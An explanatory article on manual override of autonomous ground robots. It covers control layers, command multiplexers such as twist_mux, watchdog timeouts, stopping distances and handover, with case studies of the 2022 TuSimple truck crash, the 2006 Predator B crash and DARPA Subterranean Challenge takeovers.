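# Manual override of autonomous robots: how it works, when it rescues a robot and when it causes failures

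## What a manual override is and which part of the robot it replaces

An autonomous ground robot is a vehicle that drives itself to a destination set by a person or a scheduling program. Its onboard software works out the route, the speed and the turns. Delivery robots, warehouse carts, planetary rovers and the machines that search mines and collapsed buildings all work roughly like this. Many of them also have a manual override, a mode in which a person's commands replace those of the robot's autonomy system. The person often controls the robot from a distance, using a joystick and camera images, which engineers call teleoperation.

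A manual override lets a person take over from some or all of the programs that make a robot autonomous. These programs run in a chain, each passing a simpler instruction to the next, and a person can take over at almost any point. The programs before that point stop affecting the robot's motion, while those after it keep working as before. The point where the person takes over therefore determines most of what a manual mode can and cannot do.

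### One command, from goal to motors

Suppose a robot in a storeroom is told to drive to the loading door. Many robots navigate with Nav2, a free package for ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2, a framework for connecting robot programs). According to Nav2's *Navigation Concepts*, a planner first computes a path from the robot's current position to the goal. It uses a map of the whole area, a grid whose cells are marked as free, occupied, unknown or too close to an obstacle. The site's owner can mark keep-out zones and areas with a lower speed limit on the map. The planner also needs the robot's estimated position and its footprint, the outline it covers on the floor, which changes when the robot picks up a pallet.

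The path then goes to a path-following controller, which has a smaller map of the immediate surroundings. The controller repeatedly projects the robot's motion a short way ahead and looks for a motion that follows the path and is feasible in those surroundings. In older versions of ROS, this controller was called the "local planner". People still often use "the planner" to mean both the controller and the program that produces the path, because together they choose the path and speed.

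What comes out of ROS's *Nav2 Controller* is a velocity command: a forward speed v, in metres per second, and a turning rate ω, in radians per second. Below this point there is no map. On a robot that steers by running its left and right wheels at different speeds, a component such as ROS's *diff_drive_controller* reads v and ω and works out a speed for each wheel. ros2_control's *Wheeled Mobile Robot Kinematics* gives the conversion, with w for the distance between the wheels:

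v_left = v − ωw/2

v_right = v + ωw/2

With wheels half a metre apart, a command of 1.0 m/s and 0.8 rad/s sets the left wheel to 0.8 m/s and the right wheel to 1.2 m/s. The motors then try to hold those speeds, and the robot curves left on a circle of radius v/ω, or 1.25 metres.

Information is lost at each step. The planner has the goal and the whole map. The path-following controller has the path and the obstacles within its own small map. The wheel component has the wheel spacing, some speed limits and the wheel readings, and each motor has a single number to match. The pair (1.0, 0.8) contains no information about whether the floor ahead is clear or ends in a staircase.

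On rough ground, the upper layers may account for more than obstacles. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes traversability as whether, and how safely, a given robot can cross a given piece of terrain. Assessing it involves models of the robot's mechanics, which can estimate how steep a slope the robot can manage and how close it is to rolling over. Any check against tipping over therefore also tends to be in the layers above the velocity command.

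### Where a person can step in

Carnegie Mellon University's robots are a good example of the possible entry points, because the operator can switch between them during a mission. The university's team had competed in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021 and required one person to manage a group of robots underground. *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (Sriganesh, Maier and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting software, which has four modes.

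| Mode | What the operator supplies | What the software still does |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | The order to explore | Chooses where to go, finds the way, avoids obstacles |
| Waypoint | A target location | Finds a way there, avoids obstacles |
| Smart joystick | A direction | Steers around obstacles and through narrow gaps |
| Full manual | The motion itself | Carries it out |

Biorobotics Lab's *Full Stack Autonomy* (2023), also from Carnegie Mellon, adds a finer level of control, in which the operator can bias the exploration planner towards a part of the site but the robot still picks its own targets.

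The modes are nested in a related open-source system by Ji Zhang at the same university. According to TARE Robotics' *Simulation System Setup*, its exploration planner and its long-range route planner both run on top of waypoint mode. They produce waypoints, and a lower layer drives the vehicle to them. An operator who clicks on the map is therefore doing the route planner's job. The manual warns that a waypoint too far away can leave the vehicle stuck in a dead end, because the lower layer plans using only the vehicle's immediate surroundings. Smart joystick mode uses the same lower layer. TARE Robotics' *Collision Avoidance* explains that pushing the stick sets a very distant waypoint, of which only the direction matters. That layer then looks for a collision-free path in roughly that direction, so steering toward a wall doesn't necessarily cause a collision.

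In full manual mode on this system, the sticks set the forward speed, the sideways speed (its wheels allow sideways travel) and the turning rate, without any input from the planner. Nudging the main stick during a mission switches the robot to smart joystick mode, which is the default. The operator has to press a separate button to get full manual mode.

The level of automation that suits an operator may depend on the task. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues, 2021), 20 people moved a video-call robot around a mock apartment. In one condition they drove it with the mouse while it slowed automatically near obstacles, and in the other they clicked on a destination and the robot found the way. Clicking worked better on the simple tasks and driving on the complex ones. Workload and awareness of the surroundings followed the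 same pattern. The study is small, neither condition was full manual control, and people in the click-to-go condition were free to switch to driving. Still, it is some evidence for giving operators more than one way to control a robot.

### Driving a vehicle and advising it

For road vehicles, *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) divides these options into remote driving and remote assistance. In remote driving, the system is fully under remote control, while in remote assistance the vehicle gets help with a particular event but remains responsible for the driving. The difference matters when the person is wrong, because a vehicle that only takes advice can reject the advice.

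An operator can use the same input device to drive a vehicle remotely or to assist it. For example, the operator may place a string of points on a camera image or map. If each point comes with a speed and the vehicle follows the string exactly, the survey classifies this as trajectory guidance, a form of remote driving, because the human handles both perception and planning and the vehicle only tracks the path. If the vehicle's own planner treats the points as suggestions and deviates from them when its sensors detect an obstacle, this is waypoint guidance, a form of assistance in which the vehicle makes the final decision. In one more limited form of assistance, the operator draws a polygon around something the vehicle has mistaken for an obstacle, the software reclassifies that area as free space, and the vehicle resumes driving on its own.

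The survey classifies shared control as a form of remote driving. The operator has a steering wheel and pedals, but software on board can overrule a command that would cause a collision. Calling a vehicle remotely driven therefore doesn't mean it will carry out every command the driver gives.

*Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025) favours a form of advice in which the operator works directly with the vehicle's planner, citing lower mental demand, less risk from human error and less sensitivity to a bad network. However, advice requires more of the vehicle to be working. Waypoint guidance needs working perception and a working trajectory planner, and Majstorović and colleagues add that it can produce slow, stop-and-go progress.

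### Why the fallback is usually a velocity command

Robots tend to call for a person after something in the upper layers has failed. Nav2 first tries to recover by backing the robot up, spinning it on the spot, or clearing the map in case the obstacles on it are false. After a total failure, it can send an operator an email or a text message. By then the position estimate may be wrong or the planner may find no path, and a new waypoint from the operator would pass through the same faulty programs. The Carnegie Mellon software discards a request for smart joystick mode if SLAM, which builds the map and locates the robot on it, has not started.

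A direct velocity command depends on none of this, because the wheel component needs only v, ω and the wheel spacing. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) describes the same arrangement for cars, in which the operator sends a desired velocity and steering signal based on video and other sensor data.

Some manual modes work at an even lower level of control. PX4 is a widely used open-source autopilot, and its *Drive Modes (Differential Rover)* page lists the measurements each mode requires. Manual mode passes the stick positions straight to the motors and requires no measurements, so the driver has to correct for a slope by hand. Acro mode holds the turning rate and needs a sensor for it. Position mode is the closest to a true velocity command because it holds both speed and turning rate, but it also keeps the rover on a straight line, which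 requires GPS. A person who wants a mode that works when everything else has failed will pick the one that requires the fewest measurements. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, also has a manual mode that needs no position estimate, and its *Manual mode* page advises drivers always to keep one switch position assigned to it.

The velocity command also works on other kinds of robots. A car-like robot turns v and ω into a steering angle, arctan(lω/v), where l is the distance between its axles. With axles 0.6 metres apart, the storeroom command from earlier gives a steering angle of about 26 degrees. A car can't turn on the spot, so it can't carry out a command with ω but no v. On the humanoid in Menlo's *Robot Control*, a velocity command starts the walking software, which moves the legs. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023) describes the general pattern,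 in which a control loop on the robot turns the person's references into commands for the joints.

An operator can bypass that loop and command the joints directly, but this is unworkable for steering a walking robot through a doorway with a joystick. Boston Dynamics' *Joint Control API (Beta)* lets a program set the position, speed and load of every joint of its four-legged robot Spot. Menlo's direct joint mode takes 25 positions at a time, each of which drives a motor.

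### What the override removes and what it leaves

A direct velocity command bypasses the keep-out zones, the map's speed limits, the robot's footprint and the search for a collision-free path. The operator's screen may still show hazards, but Feng and colleagues say that in direct teleoperation such displays inform the operator without constraining the command. The operator is then the only check at that level, unless the builders have added a safety filter, which is software that limits or blocks dangerous commands whoever sends them.

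Lower-level checks still apply during a manual override. ROS's wheel component can limit speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and it stops the robot when commands stop arriving. ArduPilot limits how fast the throttle can change, even in Manual mode.

The Create 3, a small educational robot from the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, has an unusually full set of automatic safeguards. iRobot's *Create® 3 Safety Overrides* gives a top speed of 0.306 m/s, chosen so that the robot can stop when its sensors detect a drop. Those sensors are only at the front, so the robot also brakes if someone backs it up further than it has just driven forwards. iRobot's *Reflexes* describes short automatic reactions to a bump, a drop or a dangling wheel, which take precedence over user commands while they last.

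Two parameters turn these protections off. One removes the backing-up limit and raises the top speed to 0.460 m/s, and the other disables the reflexes. Trossen Robotics' *Create® 3 Setup*, for a research robot built on the same base, turns both protections off by default. TARE Robotics' *Other Useful Features* also describes a message that turns off collision checking on Zhang's system while the robot navigates by itself. The name of a mode therefore doesn't reliably indicate which checks are running, so an operator has to know the settings of the particular machine.

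A person's command does not always take priority. On the Create 3, according to iRobot's *Moving the Robot*, velocity commands have lower priority than the built-in behaviours, so the robot ignores the joystick until a running behaviour ends or someone cancels it. The robot also temporarily turns all its safety features back on when a behaviour starts, so it may have protections during its own manoeuvres that it lacks when a person is driving.

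### Stopping is a separate function

An emergency stop halts the robot or cuts its power. It can't steer, so a robot that has stopped across a doorway or halfway up a ramp stays there until someone drives it off or carries it. With a dead-man control, manual commands take effect only while the driver holds a button or grip. F1TENTH's *Manual Control*, for a small self-driving race car, uses a button on an ordinary game controller as the dead-man control.

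Stopping is usually safe for a wheeled robot on level ground, but it is riskier for a legged one. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* offers two kinds of stop for the four-legged Spot. One cuts motor power immediately, and the other has the robot try to halt and sit down before the power is cut. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* recommends the second where possible, because a sudden loss of power makes the robot drop. A controlled stop needs room, however, and Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users of its four-legged robot to allow up to about a metre on flat ground and more on slopes.

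On a robot that balances on two wheels, ArduPilot's Manual and Hold modes control only how far the robot leans, according to *Balance Bot Control Modes*. The robot can therefore keep rolling while upright, even in Hold mode. If an operator switches to either mode while the robot is moving, it may speed up and crash. ArduPilot recommends driving these robots in Acro mode instead, where the operator commands speed and turning rate and the software works out the lean.

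## How the robot decides whose commands to obey

A robot with a manual mode has at least two programs that can send velocity commands. One turns the operator's stick movements into commands, and the other follows the planned path. Both may send commands many times a second, at the same time. If all of these reached the motors, each new command would replace the last, and the robot would jerk between the operator's commands and the planned path. A command multiplexer prevents this by choosing which program's commands reach the motors.

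### A priority multiplexer, step by step

The simplest multiplexers rank the sources. twist_mux is a free one for ROS, where a velocity command goes by the name "twist". According to ROS's documentation, each source has a name, a channel on which its commands arrive, a priority from 0 to 255, and a watchdog timeout, after which the multiplexer treats a silent source as absent. The documentation gives an example with four sources:

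| Source | Priority | Timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick | 100 | 0.5 s |
| Tablet | 100 | 0.5 s |
| Keyboard | 90 | 0.5 s |
| Autonomous navigation | 10 | 0.5 s |

The source code, Fernandez and Gevatter's *twist_mux.cpp* (2014), runs the same check every time a command arrives from any source:

1. Record the command and its time of arrival.
2. Find the highest priority among the locks that are on. (A lock is an on/off signal that blocks low-ranked sources.)
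3. Rule out every source that has been silent for longer than its timeout, and every source that ranks below that lock.
4. Pick the highest-ranked source that remains.
5. If the new command came from that source, pass it on unchanged. Otherwise drop it.

An operator takes over by moving the stick. The planner can keep sending commands, but the multiplexer drops them if a joystick command has arrived in the last half second. The check adds less than a millisecond of delay.

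The search in step 4 replaces its current choice only when it finds a strictly higher priority, so if two sources tie, the one listed first wins. In the example, the joystick therefore overrides the tablet. The documentation advises against equal priorities. The search also starts from a priority of zero, so in this code a source with priority 0 can never drive the robot, although the documentation allows that value.

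The multiplexer sends a command only when it receives one, so if every source stops sending, it outputs nothing, not even a command to stop. The robot then depends on the separate timeout in the wheel component, further down the chain, to stop it.

The timeout also can't detect a command that arrives late, because it measures only the time since the last command arrived. *Program Listing for File topic_handle.hpp* (Fernandez, Gevatter and colleagues, 2020) shows that the newer ROS 2 code counts a command's age from the moment it reaches the multiplexer, so a command delayed for three seconds by a congested network is treated as new. If the link died and a relay program on the robot kept repeating the last stick position, those commands would also appear to come from a live operator. Attaching a creation time to each command would make it possible to detect both problems. ROS's *twist_mux*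 page lists support for time-stamped commands since October 2024, but a robot's builder still has to ensure that some component checks the stamp against the clock.

A person's commands don't have to have the highest priority. *Parameters for cmd_vel_mux*, a question on a ROS help forum about an older multiplexer, quotes a configuration that gives a "safe reactive controller" priority 10 and the keyboard 7, so the controller can override the person driving. The example in ROS's *twist_mux_controller* gives manual commands priority 100, autonomous ones 10 and those on a channel labelled "unknown" 1, so a program using the "unknown" channel can move the robot only when no manual or autonomous commands are active.

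### Locks that block a source

Each lock in twist_mux has a priority and, while it is on, blocks every command source with a lower priority. The documentation's example includes a "pause navigation" lock with priority 100. It blocks the planner and the keyboard but not the joystick or tablet, which also have priority 100, so an operator can pause the planner and still drive the robot.

Locks can have timeouts too. ROS's *Class LockTopicHandle* states that a lock counts as on when it goes silent, whereas a source of commands that goes silent loses control of the robot. A lock therefore blocks the sources below it if the program controlling it crashes, and also at start-up, before it has sent its first signal. This is the cautious choice, but a timeout of zero turns it off, and both locks in the documentation's example have a timeout of zero. With that setting, a lock whose program crashes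 stays as it was.

### A behaviour tree that can refuse a request

In Carnegie Mellon's software, whose modes run from full manual to exploration, Sriganesh and colleagues use a behaviour tree to control mode changes, so a joystick command doesn't take control just by arriving. A behaviour tree is a branching set of conditions and actions that a robot works through to decide what to do next. When the operator requests a mode, the tree checks that mode's conditions, which can concern the hardware, the surroundings or the health of other programs. If the conditions hold, the tree switches the robot to the new mode and sets the multiplexer to open the right channel. Otherwise, it discards the request. For example, a request for smart joystick mode fails if no joystick commands are reaching the robot.

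In this design, the multiplexer passes the commands that belong to the current mode, without ranking them. A source that starts or stops sending does not change the mode by itself. Sriganesh and colleagues drew partly on the experience of a rival team in the DARPA challenge, whose software automatically restarted failed components. They concluded that a restart must not produce conflicting commands. A restarted planner can't take over a robot in manual mode if the planner's channel is closed.

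A priority multiplexer is quicker to build than a behaviour tree. It also has an advantage in an emergency because it passes the operator's commands to the wheels without checking any conditions, whereas a badly written condition in a behaviour tree can block them. The lack of checks becomes a disadvantage when the robot returns to autonomy, because the planner's commands also get through unchecked. It therefore makes sense to set few conditions for taking over and many for giving control back. A behaviour tree can do this, but a multiplexer that only ranks command sources cannot.

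The Carnegie Mellon system also has to choose between operators, since several base stations may be on the same network. A separate module on each robot, the command interface, records which base station has authority and discards messages from all the others. Any base station can request control, and the module grants it unless another station holds a "lock" on the robot. Only the station in control can release the lock. Unlike a lock in twist_mux, which blocks lower-ranked programs, this one blocks other operators. The operator's screen shows who is in control and any requests from others.

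A control lock prevents two people from steering one robot without realising it. But if only the base station holding the lock can release it, a crash at that station leaves the lock in place. The robot therefore needs a way to drop the lock when its holder disappears from the network. Otherwise a second operator can't take control, even with a good link.

### How far a robot travels after the link drops

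Suppose the radio link fails while an operator is driving, and no other source is sending commands. Until the watchdog timeout T runs out, the motors keep following the last command. Then the robot brakes. With speed v and braking deceleration a, the total distance is

d = vT + v²/(2a)

With a timeout of 0.5 s and braking of 1 m/s², the distances are:

| Speed | On the last command | Braking | Total |
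|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.13 m | 0.38 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.75 m | 1.13 m | 1.88 m |
| 2 m/s | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m |

Doubling the speed from 1 to 2 m/s triples the stopping distance, because the braking part grows with the square of the speed. If an operator can count on only 2 metres of clear floor, the same formula gives a maximum speed of about 1.56 m/s.

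The robot also keeps turning. The storeroom command from the previous section (1.0 m/s and 0.8 rad/s) turns it 0.4 radians, about 23 degrees, before the timeout runs out. If both wheels then slow down in proportion, the robot turns another 23 degrees while braking and ends up facing well away from where the operator was pointing it.

Shortening the timeout reduces the stopping distance only modestly, because most of that distance is braking. At 2 m/s, cutting the timeout from 0.5 to 0.2 s reduces the total from 3 to 2.4 metres. A shorter timeout also makes the robot more likely to stop and start when the radio link is poor. At ten commands a second, the robot can miss about four messages in a row before stopping if the timeout is 0.5 s, but only about one if it is 0.2 s. Harder braking saves more distance, but a sudden stop can tip a tall robot over.

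A watchdog can't detect an absent driver whose controller is still working. If someone drops a gamepad and the stick jams against the floor, fresh commands keep arriving. A dead-man control would stop the robot, because nobody is holding the button. The two work best together, since the watchdog only checks the link and the dead-man control checks that someone is holding the controller.

Builders have to decide what a robot does when its operator releases the override control. Many machines stop. *BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022) reports robot-arm experiments in which releasing the control instead let a learned program carry on. The program attempted tasks such as moving household objects while a person stood behind the robot and watched. The person could grip an "override" switch to take full control briefly and correct a mistake. This suits a supervisor with a clear view, who lets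 go because the problem is over. It would be dangerous on a vehicle out of the driver's sight, because the driver may have let go after tripping.

### When silence sets the planner moving again

The stopping distances above assume that nothing else is sending commands, which is often false on a robot with a plain priority multiplexer. According to the twist_mux documentation, when a source stops sending commands, "other topics are selected" after the timeout. The topic with the next-highest priority is usually the planner's.

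Suppose the storeroom robot is heading for the loading door at 1 m/s when the operator sees an open stairwell that is missing from the map, takes over and starts backing the robot away. Nobody cancels the trip, so the planner keeps sending forward commands, which the multiplexer drops. Then the link fails. The robot keeps reversing for half a second, until the joystick's timeout expires. The multiplexer then passes on the next planner command, which arrives perhaps a twentieth of a second later, and the robot drives forward, towards the stairs. The wheel component's own watchdog doesn't stop it, because fresh commands resume after at most a brief gap.

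The same thing can happen even with a perfect link. If an operator lets go of the stick to look at the map, and the joystick program sends nothing while the stick is at rest, the planner takes control of the robot half a second later. A dead-man button can make this worse, because the operator releases it expecting the robot to stop, but releasing it cuts off the only commands that were overriding the planner.

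Returning to the planner when commands stop is useful in a mine, where an exploring robot will drive out of radio range and its operators want it to carry on. It is also the right response if a person had only nudged the robot around a puddle, but the wrong one if the person took over because the planner was about to do something dangerous. A priority multiplexer can't distinguish these two cases because it has only the commands' ranks and arrival times.

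A pause lock can record that an operator has taken over. A small program on the robot can turn the lock on when the first joystick command arrives, and turn it off only when the operator deliberately hands control back. If the link fails while the lock is on, the joystick times out, the planner stays blocked, and the wheel component stops the robot. The program runs on the robot, so it works without the link. If nobody has taken over, the lock is off and the robot can still travel out of range.

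In another arrangement, the operator's base station sends a steady "not paused" signal. If the link fails, the signal stops and the lock comes on automatically. The lock's timeout should be somewhat shorter than the joystick's, or a few planner commands could get through after the joystick times out and before the lock comes on. This arrangement is stricter because the robot can't move autonomously without a link, so it would suit a delivery robot on a pavement better than one in a mine.

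### Handing control back safely

Blocking the planner gives the operator time, but the robot eventually has to return to autonomy. A safe handover has to account for the old plan, the robot's position and speed, and the operator's belief about who is in control.

The old plan should go first. It started from a place the robot has since left, and it may lead straight back to the reason for the takeover. UGV-CBRN, a tracked robot for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear disasters, does this automatically. Schwaiger, Muster and colleagues (2024), in *UGV-CBRN*, describe two priority multiplexers on the robot, which they built to support the Austrian Armed Forces and tested at a disused nuclear power plant. The first chooses between the operator's velocity commands and those of the navigation software. The second chooses between goals, with these sources in descending order:

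1. a routine that returns the robot to its starting point
2. a program that clears the current plan when the operator starts driving
3. a goal that the operator sets on the map
4. the exploration software

When an operator takes over with the joystick, their commands temporarily override the planner's. Manual driving also discards the active goal, so the planner has no earlier trip to resume.

When control passes from a higher-ranked source to a lower one, such as from the operator to the planner, the first multiplexer imposes a 5-second cooldown. Schwaiger and colleagues say this is to prevent oscillation. With a half-second timeout and no cooldown, an operator who taps the stick, pauses for 0.6 s to look, and taps again would hand the robot to the planner during each pause, and the two could push it back and forth. Five seconds covers most such pauses. It also gives someone standing near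 the robot a moment to step away, but a cooldown alone only delays the trap described above, because if the old goal were still active, the robot would set off for the stairwell five seconds later.

If the connection fails, the return routine replaces the robot's old goal and sends the robot back to where mapping began. This requires a position estimate and map accurate enough to drive by, but a faulty position estimate may be why the operator took over. The routine outranks the operator's goals in the second multiplexer as well. To prevent deadlocks, Schwaiger and colleagues let the operator override the priority multiplexer, so a fixed ranking can't keep the operator from intervening.

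The robot's estimate of its position may also be wrong after manual driving. Tracks slip, and a person driving out of a tight spot tends to turn sharply and bump into things. Schwaiger and colleagues found that 3D mapping from laser measurements alone was less robust when the robot jerked or rotated suddenly, and used a mapper that also takes data from motion sensors. Someone may also have picked the robot up and put it down elsewhere. Before planning a new path, the software should check that the laser readings match the map at the estimated position, and refuse to enter autonomous mode if they don't. In a behaviour tree, this check can be another condition for entering that mode.

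The speeds need to match too. twist_mux passes on the selected command unchanged, so if the operator is driving at 1.5 m/s and the planner's first command is 0.3 m/s, the wheel component receives that drop in a single step. An acceleration limit in the wheel component can smooth it out. It is simpler to stop the robot before handing control to the planner and have the planner start from rest, but a truck on a motorway can't do that.

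Finally, the operator has to know which mode is active. The Carnegie Mellon robots send their mode back to the base station, where the screen offers only the actions valid in that mode. ROS's *Class PriorityMuxNodelet* describes a multiplexer that publishes the name of the source whose commands it is passing on. The display should show the state the robot reports, not just the last button the operator pressed, because a request can fail or a timeout can change the source without any operator input.

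### An old command on a motorway: TuSimple, April 2022

On April 6, 2022, a truck with self-driving equipment from TuSimple was travelling at 65 mph on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, when the safety driver and test engineer in the cab tried to engage the automated system. Land Line's *TuSimple incident prompts lawsuit* (2022) describes a video in which the truck jerks left as soon as the test driver reaches over to activate the system. The truck crossed a lane and hit a concrete barrier. The safety driver took the wheel too late to avoid contact. Nobody was injured.

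TuSimple attributed the crash to human error in its report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022), a blog post on autonomous vehicle safety, reproduces the report. TuSimple said that nobody should have tried to engage the system because the computer unit had not been initialised, and that the "uninitialized vehicle control unit" turned the steering to the left. It also said the automated system was not operating at any point in the 30 seconds before contact, but it answered "Unknown" to the form's question about whether the automation was engaged.

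According to an internal TuSimple report described in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), the accident happened after someone in the cab engaged the self-driving system without properly rebooting it. The system carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old and should have been erased. At a steady 65 mph, the truck would have travelled about 2.7 miles in that time.

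Both accounts can be true, since a control unit that has not gone through its start-up routine may still hold its last command. But the detail about the old command comes from a newspaper's reading of an internal document, and the public filing does not mention it. A computer turned the wheel, so it is hard to accept that the system was "not in operation" as a description of what happened on the road.

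Researchers at Carnegie Mellon told the Journal that common safeguards would have prevented the crash. They said a driver should never be able to engage a system that isn't working properly, and the truck should never respond to commands even a couple of hundredths of a second old or turn that sharply at 65 mph, whatever the command. A timeout has to depend on speed, because at 65 mph a truck covers about 0.6 metres in two hundredths of a second and about 14.5 metres in the half second from the twist_mux example.

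Even a short timeout might not have been enough. If a program stores an old command and resends it when the system re-engages, a multiplexer that measures a command's age from its arrival accepts it as new. To prevent this, the multiplexer must check when the command was created, or the system must erase all stored commands whenever it disengages.

TuSimple grounded its fleet and added automated checks, according to the company's blog, cited in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022). The system now cannot engage unless it is fully functional, which is the first of the three safeguards. The safety blog called this a "band-aid" for one failure, and argued that if the company blamed a person for not following the procedure, it should have explained how it would get people to follow it. TuSimple (2023) announced that the federal truck safety agency had closed its investigation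 without penalties. By then the company had acknowledged that its computer system and the safety driver were both responsible, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*.

### A lever in the wrong position: Nogales, April 2006

In an earlier case, a written procedure existed but the pilot skipped it. US Customs and Border Protection patrolled the Mexican border with a Predator B, an uncrewed aircraft. A contractor's pilots flew it from a ground station with two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally sat at one, and a border agent operated the camera from the other.

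The consoles had the same levers, but each lever's function depended on which console was flying the aircraft. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a lever that controlled the engine's fuel valve at the flying console. Pushing it forward opened the valve, and the middle position closed it. At the camera console, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris, and the operator usually left it in the middle, which was the position that shut down the engine at the flying console.

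The first console froze in the early hours of April 25, 2006. Recorded data in the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) show that the pilot transferred control to the second console at 3:32:57. One second later the lever was in the stop position, and at 3:33:01 an engine-out warning appeared on a display. The checklist required a pilot in each seat and required the pilot to match the levers on the two consoles before switching. He told investigators that he was in a hurry and had not matched them.

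The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The second console's main display did not show engine data, because the camera operator did not need it. An alarm sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and a technician thought it meant the satellite link had been lost. The pilot wrongly concluded that the second console had frozen too. The NTSB found that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the problem quickly.

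Instead, he and the technician cut the radio link on purpose. The aircraft was programmed to respond to a lost link by climbing to 15,000 feet and flying a fixed course until someone regained contact. The routine started, but the software could not open the fuel valve, so the aircraft kept descending with its engine off. It sank below the radio antenna's line of sight, and the crew could not regain control. The satellite link, a possible backup, had shut down to save the battery. The aircraft crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring no one.

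The NTSB named the skipped checklist as a probable cause, along with the absence of an instructor, who was required to be present when this pilot flew. The background makes it harder to blame the accident on the pilot's haste alone. A log recorded 16 freezes since the previous December. The pilot had 27 hours on this type of aircraft and, according to his training form, had not completed handover procedures. Most of his experience with uncrewed aircraft was on the Predator A, whose console had no such lever to match.

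In this crash, control passed from one console to another rather than from a planner to a person, but ground robots can fail in the same way. A spring-loaded stick returns to zero when the driver lets go, but a lever or speed slider keeps its setting, which becomes a command as soon as its console gains control. When one operator takes over from another, the robot can therefore take on whatever speed is set on the second controller. With an automatic check that blocks the transfer if the two settings differ, operators would not need to remember a checklist. Engineers proposed such a block for the Predator's consoles after the crash. A similar aircraft operated by the Coast Guard had lost engine power in the same way in July 2004, but its crew restarted the engine.

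## When taking over rescues the robot

Taking over disables many of a robot's safeguards, so it is worth doing only when the person has something the software lacks, often knowledge of what an object is. *Air-Ground Collaboration with SPOMP* (Miller, Cladera and colleagues, 2024) describes software for a team of wheeled robots working with a drone. The paper notes that tall grass can look like an obstacle even though a robot can drive over it, while mud or sand can look smooth but be treacherous. The planner helps by labelling its surroundings as road, grass, building and so on, but a person can also recognise things the labels don't cover.

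A person may also accept a risk that the planner's settings rule out. Suppose the storeroom robot is 0.6 metres wide and its builder adds a margin of 0.1 metres on each side for errors in the map and position estimate. The planner then treats any gap narrower than 0.8 metres as closed, though a careful driver could get through one of 0.7 metres. A map with 10-centimetre cells can make this worse, because it may mark a whole cell as occupied when a wall covers only a small part of it. In the worst case, this takes almost another 10 centimetres off each side, and the planner treats a gap nearly a metre wide as closed.

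In SPOMP, a mistake of this kind can be permanent. After repeated, consistent observations that a route is impassable, a robot deletes it from its network and never tries it again. Miller and colleagues tuned the system this way because caution is usually better than damage. They also noticed that when simulated robots shared all their observations, one robot's mistake made the others more likely to avoid a usable route.

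How much margin a robot should leave depends on what is at stake. A search team might risk losing a robot to find out whether anyone is trapped behind a gap, but a delivery company wouldn't take that risk for a parcel. The builder usually has to set the margin in advance, while the operator knows how much the current mission matters.

A person can also drive a robot out when its sensing or planning has failed, because a velocity command needs neither a map nor a position estimate. Fog is a typical case. It scatters laser light, so a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) can register a solid surface in an open tunnel. Someone watching the camera images may still see enough of the tunnel to drive the robot through it.

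### Five takeovers in one hour

Team MARBLE, from the University of Colorado Boulder, came third in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge in September 2021. The team's paper, *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush et al., 2023), gives the time, length and purpose of every takeover.

The course combined tunnel, urban and cave sections and contained 40 objects, such as backpacks, phones and mannequins. Each team had an hour and one supervisor, and scored a point for each object it identified and located to within 5 metres. MARBLE sent in two four-legged Spots and two four-wheeled Huskies. Apart from driving each robot into the course at the start, the supervisor took over five times, always by sending velocity commands from the base station. The Spots' camera images arrived compressed and only about once a second.

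| Start (min:s) | Robot | Length | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:02 | First Spot | 240 s | Get through a narrow cave corridor | Reached a cavern, 2 points |
| 21:54 | Second Spot | 598 s | Cross a foggy stretch of tunnel | Reached new ground, 6 points |
| 35:04 | A Husky | 24 s | Keep it from leaving the course | Stayed inside, no points |
| 39:24 | First Spot | 200 s | Walk down a flight of stairs | Failed |
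| 49:40 | The other Husky | 21 s | Keep it from leaving the course | Stayed inside, no points |

The takeovers lasted 217 seconds on average and about 18 minutes in total. The first two led to 8 of the team's 18 points, but the paper is inconsistent about how those 8 were split. Its text lists two points for the cave and six for the fog, while its table of interventions reverses the numbers. The appendix, which covers each scored object, supports the text.

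The planner treated the cave corridor as closed. Biggie and colleagues had deliberately given the planner cautious values for the robot's width and height, so it found no route through the tightest spaces. The planner was working as intended, which may be why they wrote that no takeover resulted from a planner failure. Biggie and Heckman explain in *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems* that the autonomy system kept the robot out because a robot is more likely to get stuck or fall in a narrow space. The supervisor judged from the shape of the cave that the risk was worth taking and drove the robot in.

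If Spot had gotten stuck three minutes into the hour, the team would have lost 57 minutes of exploration by one of its two most agile robots. But succeeding that early also left the robot more time to explore the new ground. The takeover helped exploration only in the cavern, and both points also depended on the supervisor spotting the objects. During the drive, the supervisor saw a rope on the live video that the robot's detection software had missed, probably because of poor light. Near the end of the hour, the supervisor found the second object, a helmet in the cavern, while looking through saved images.

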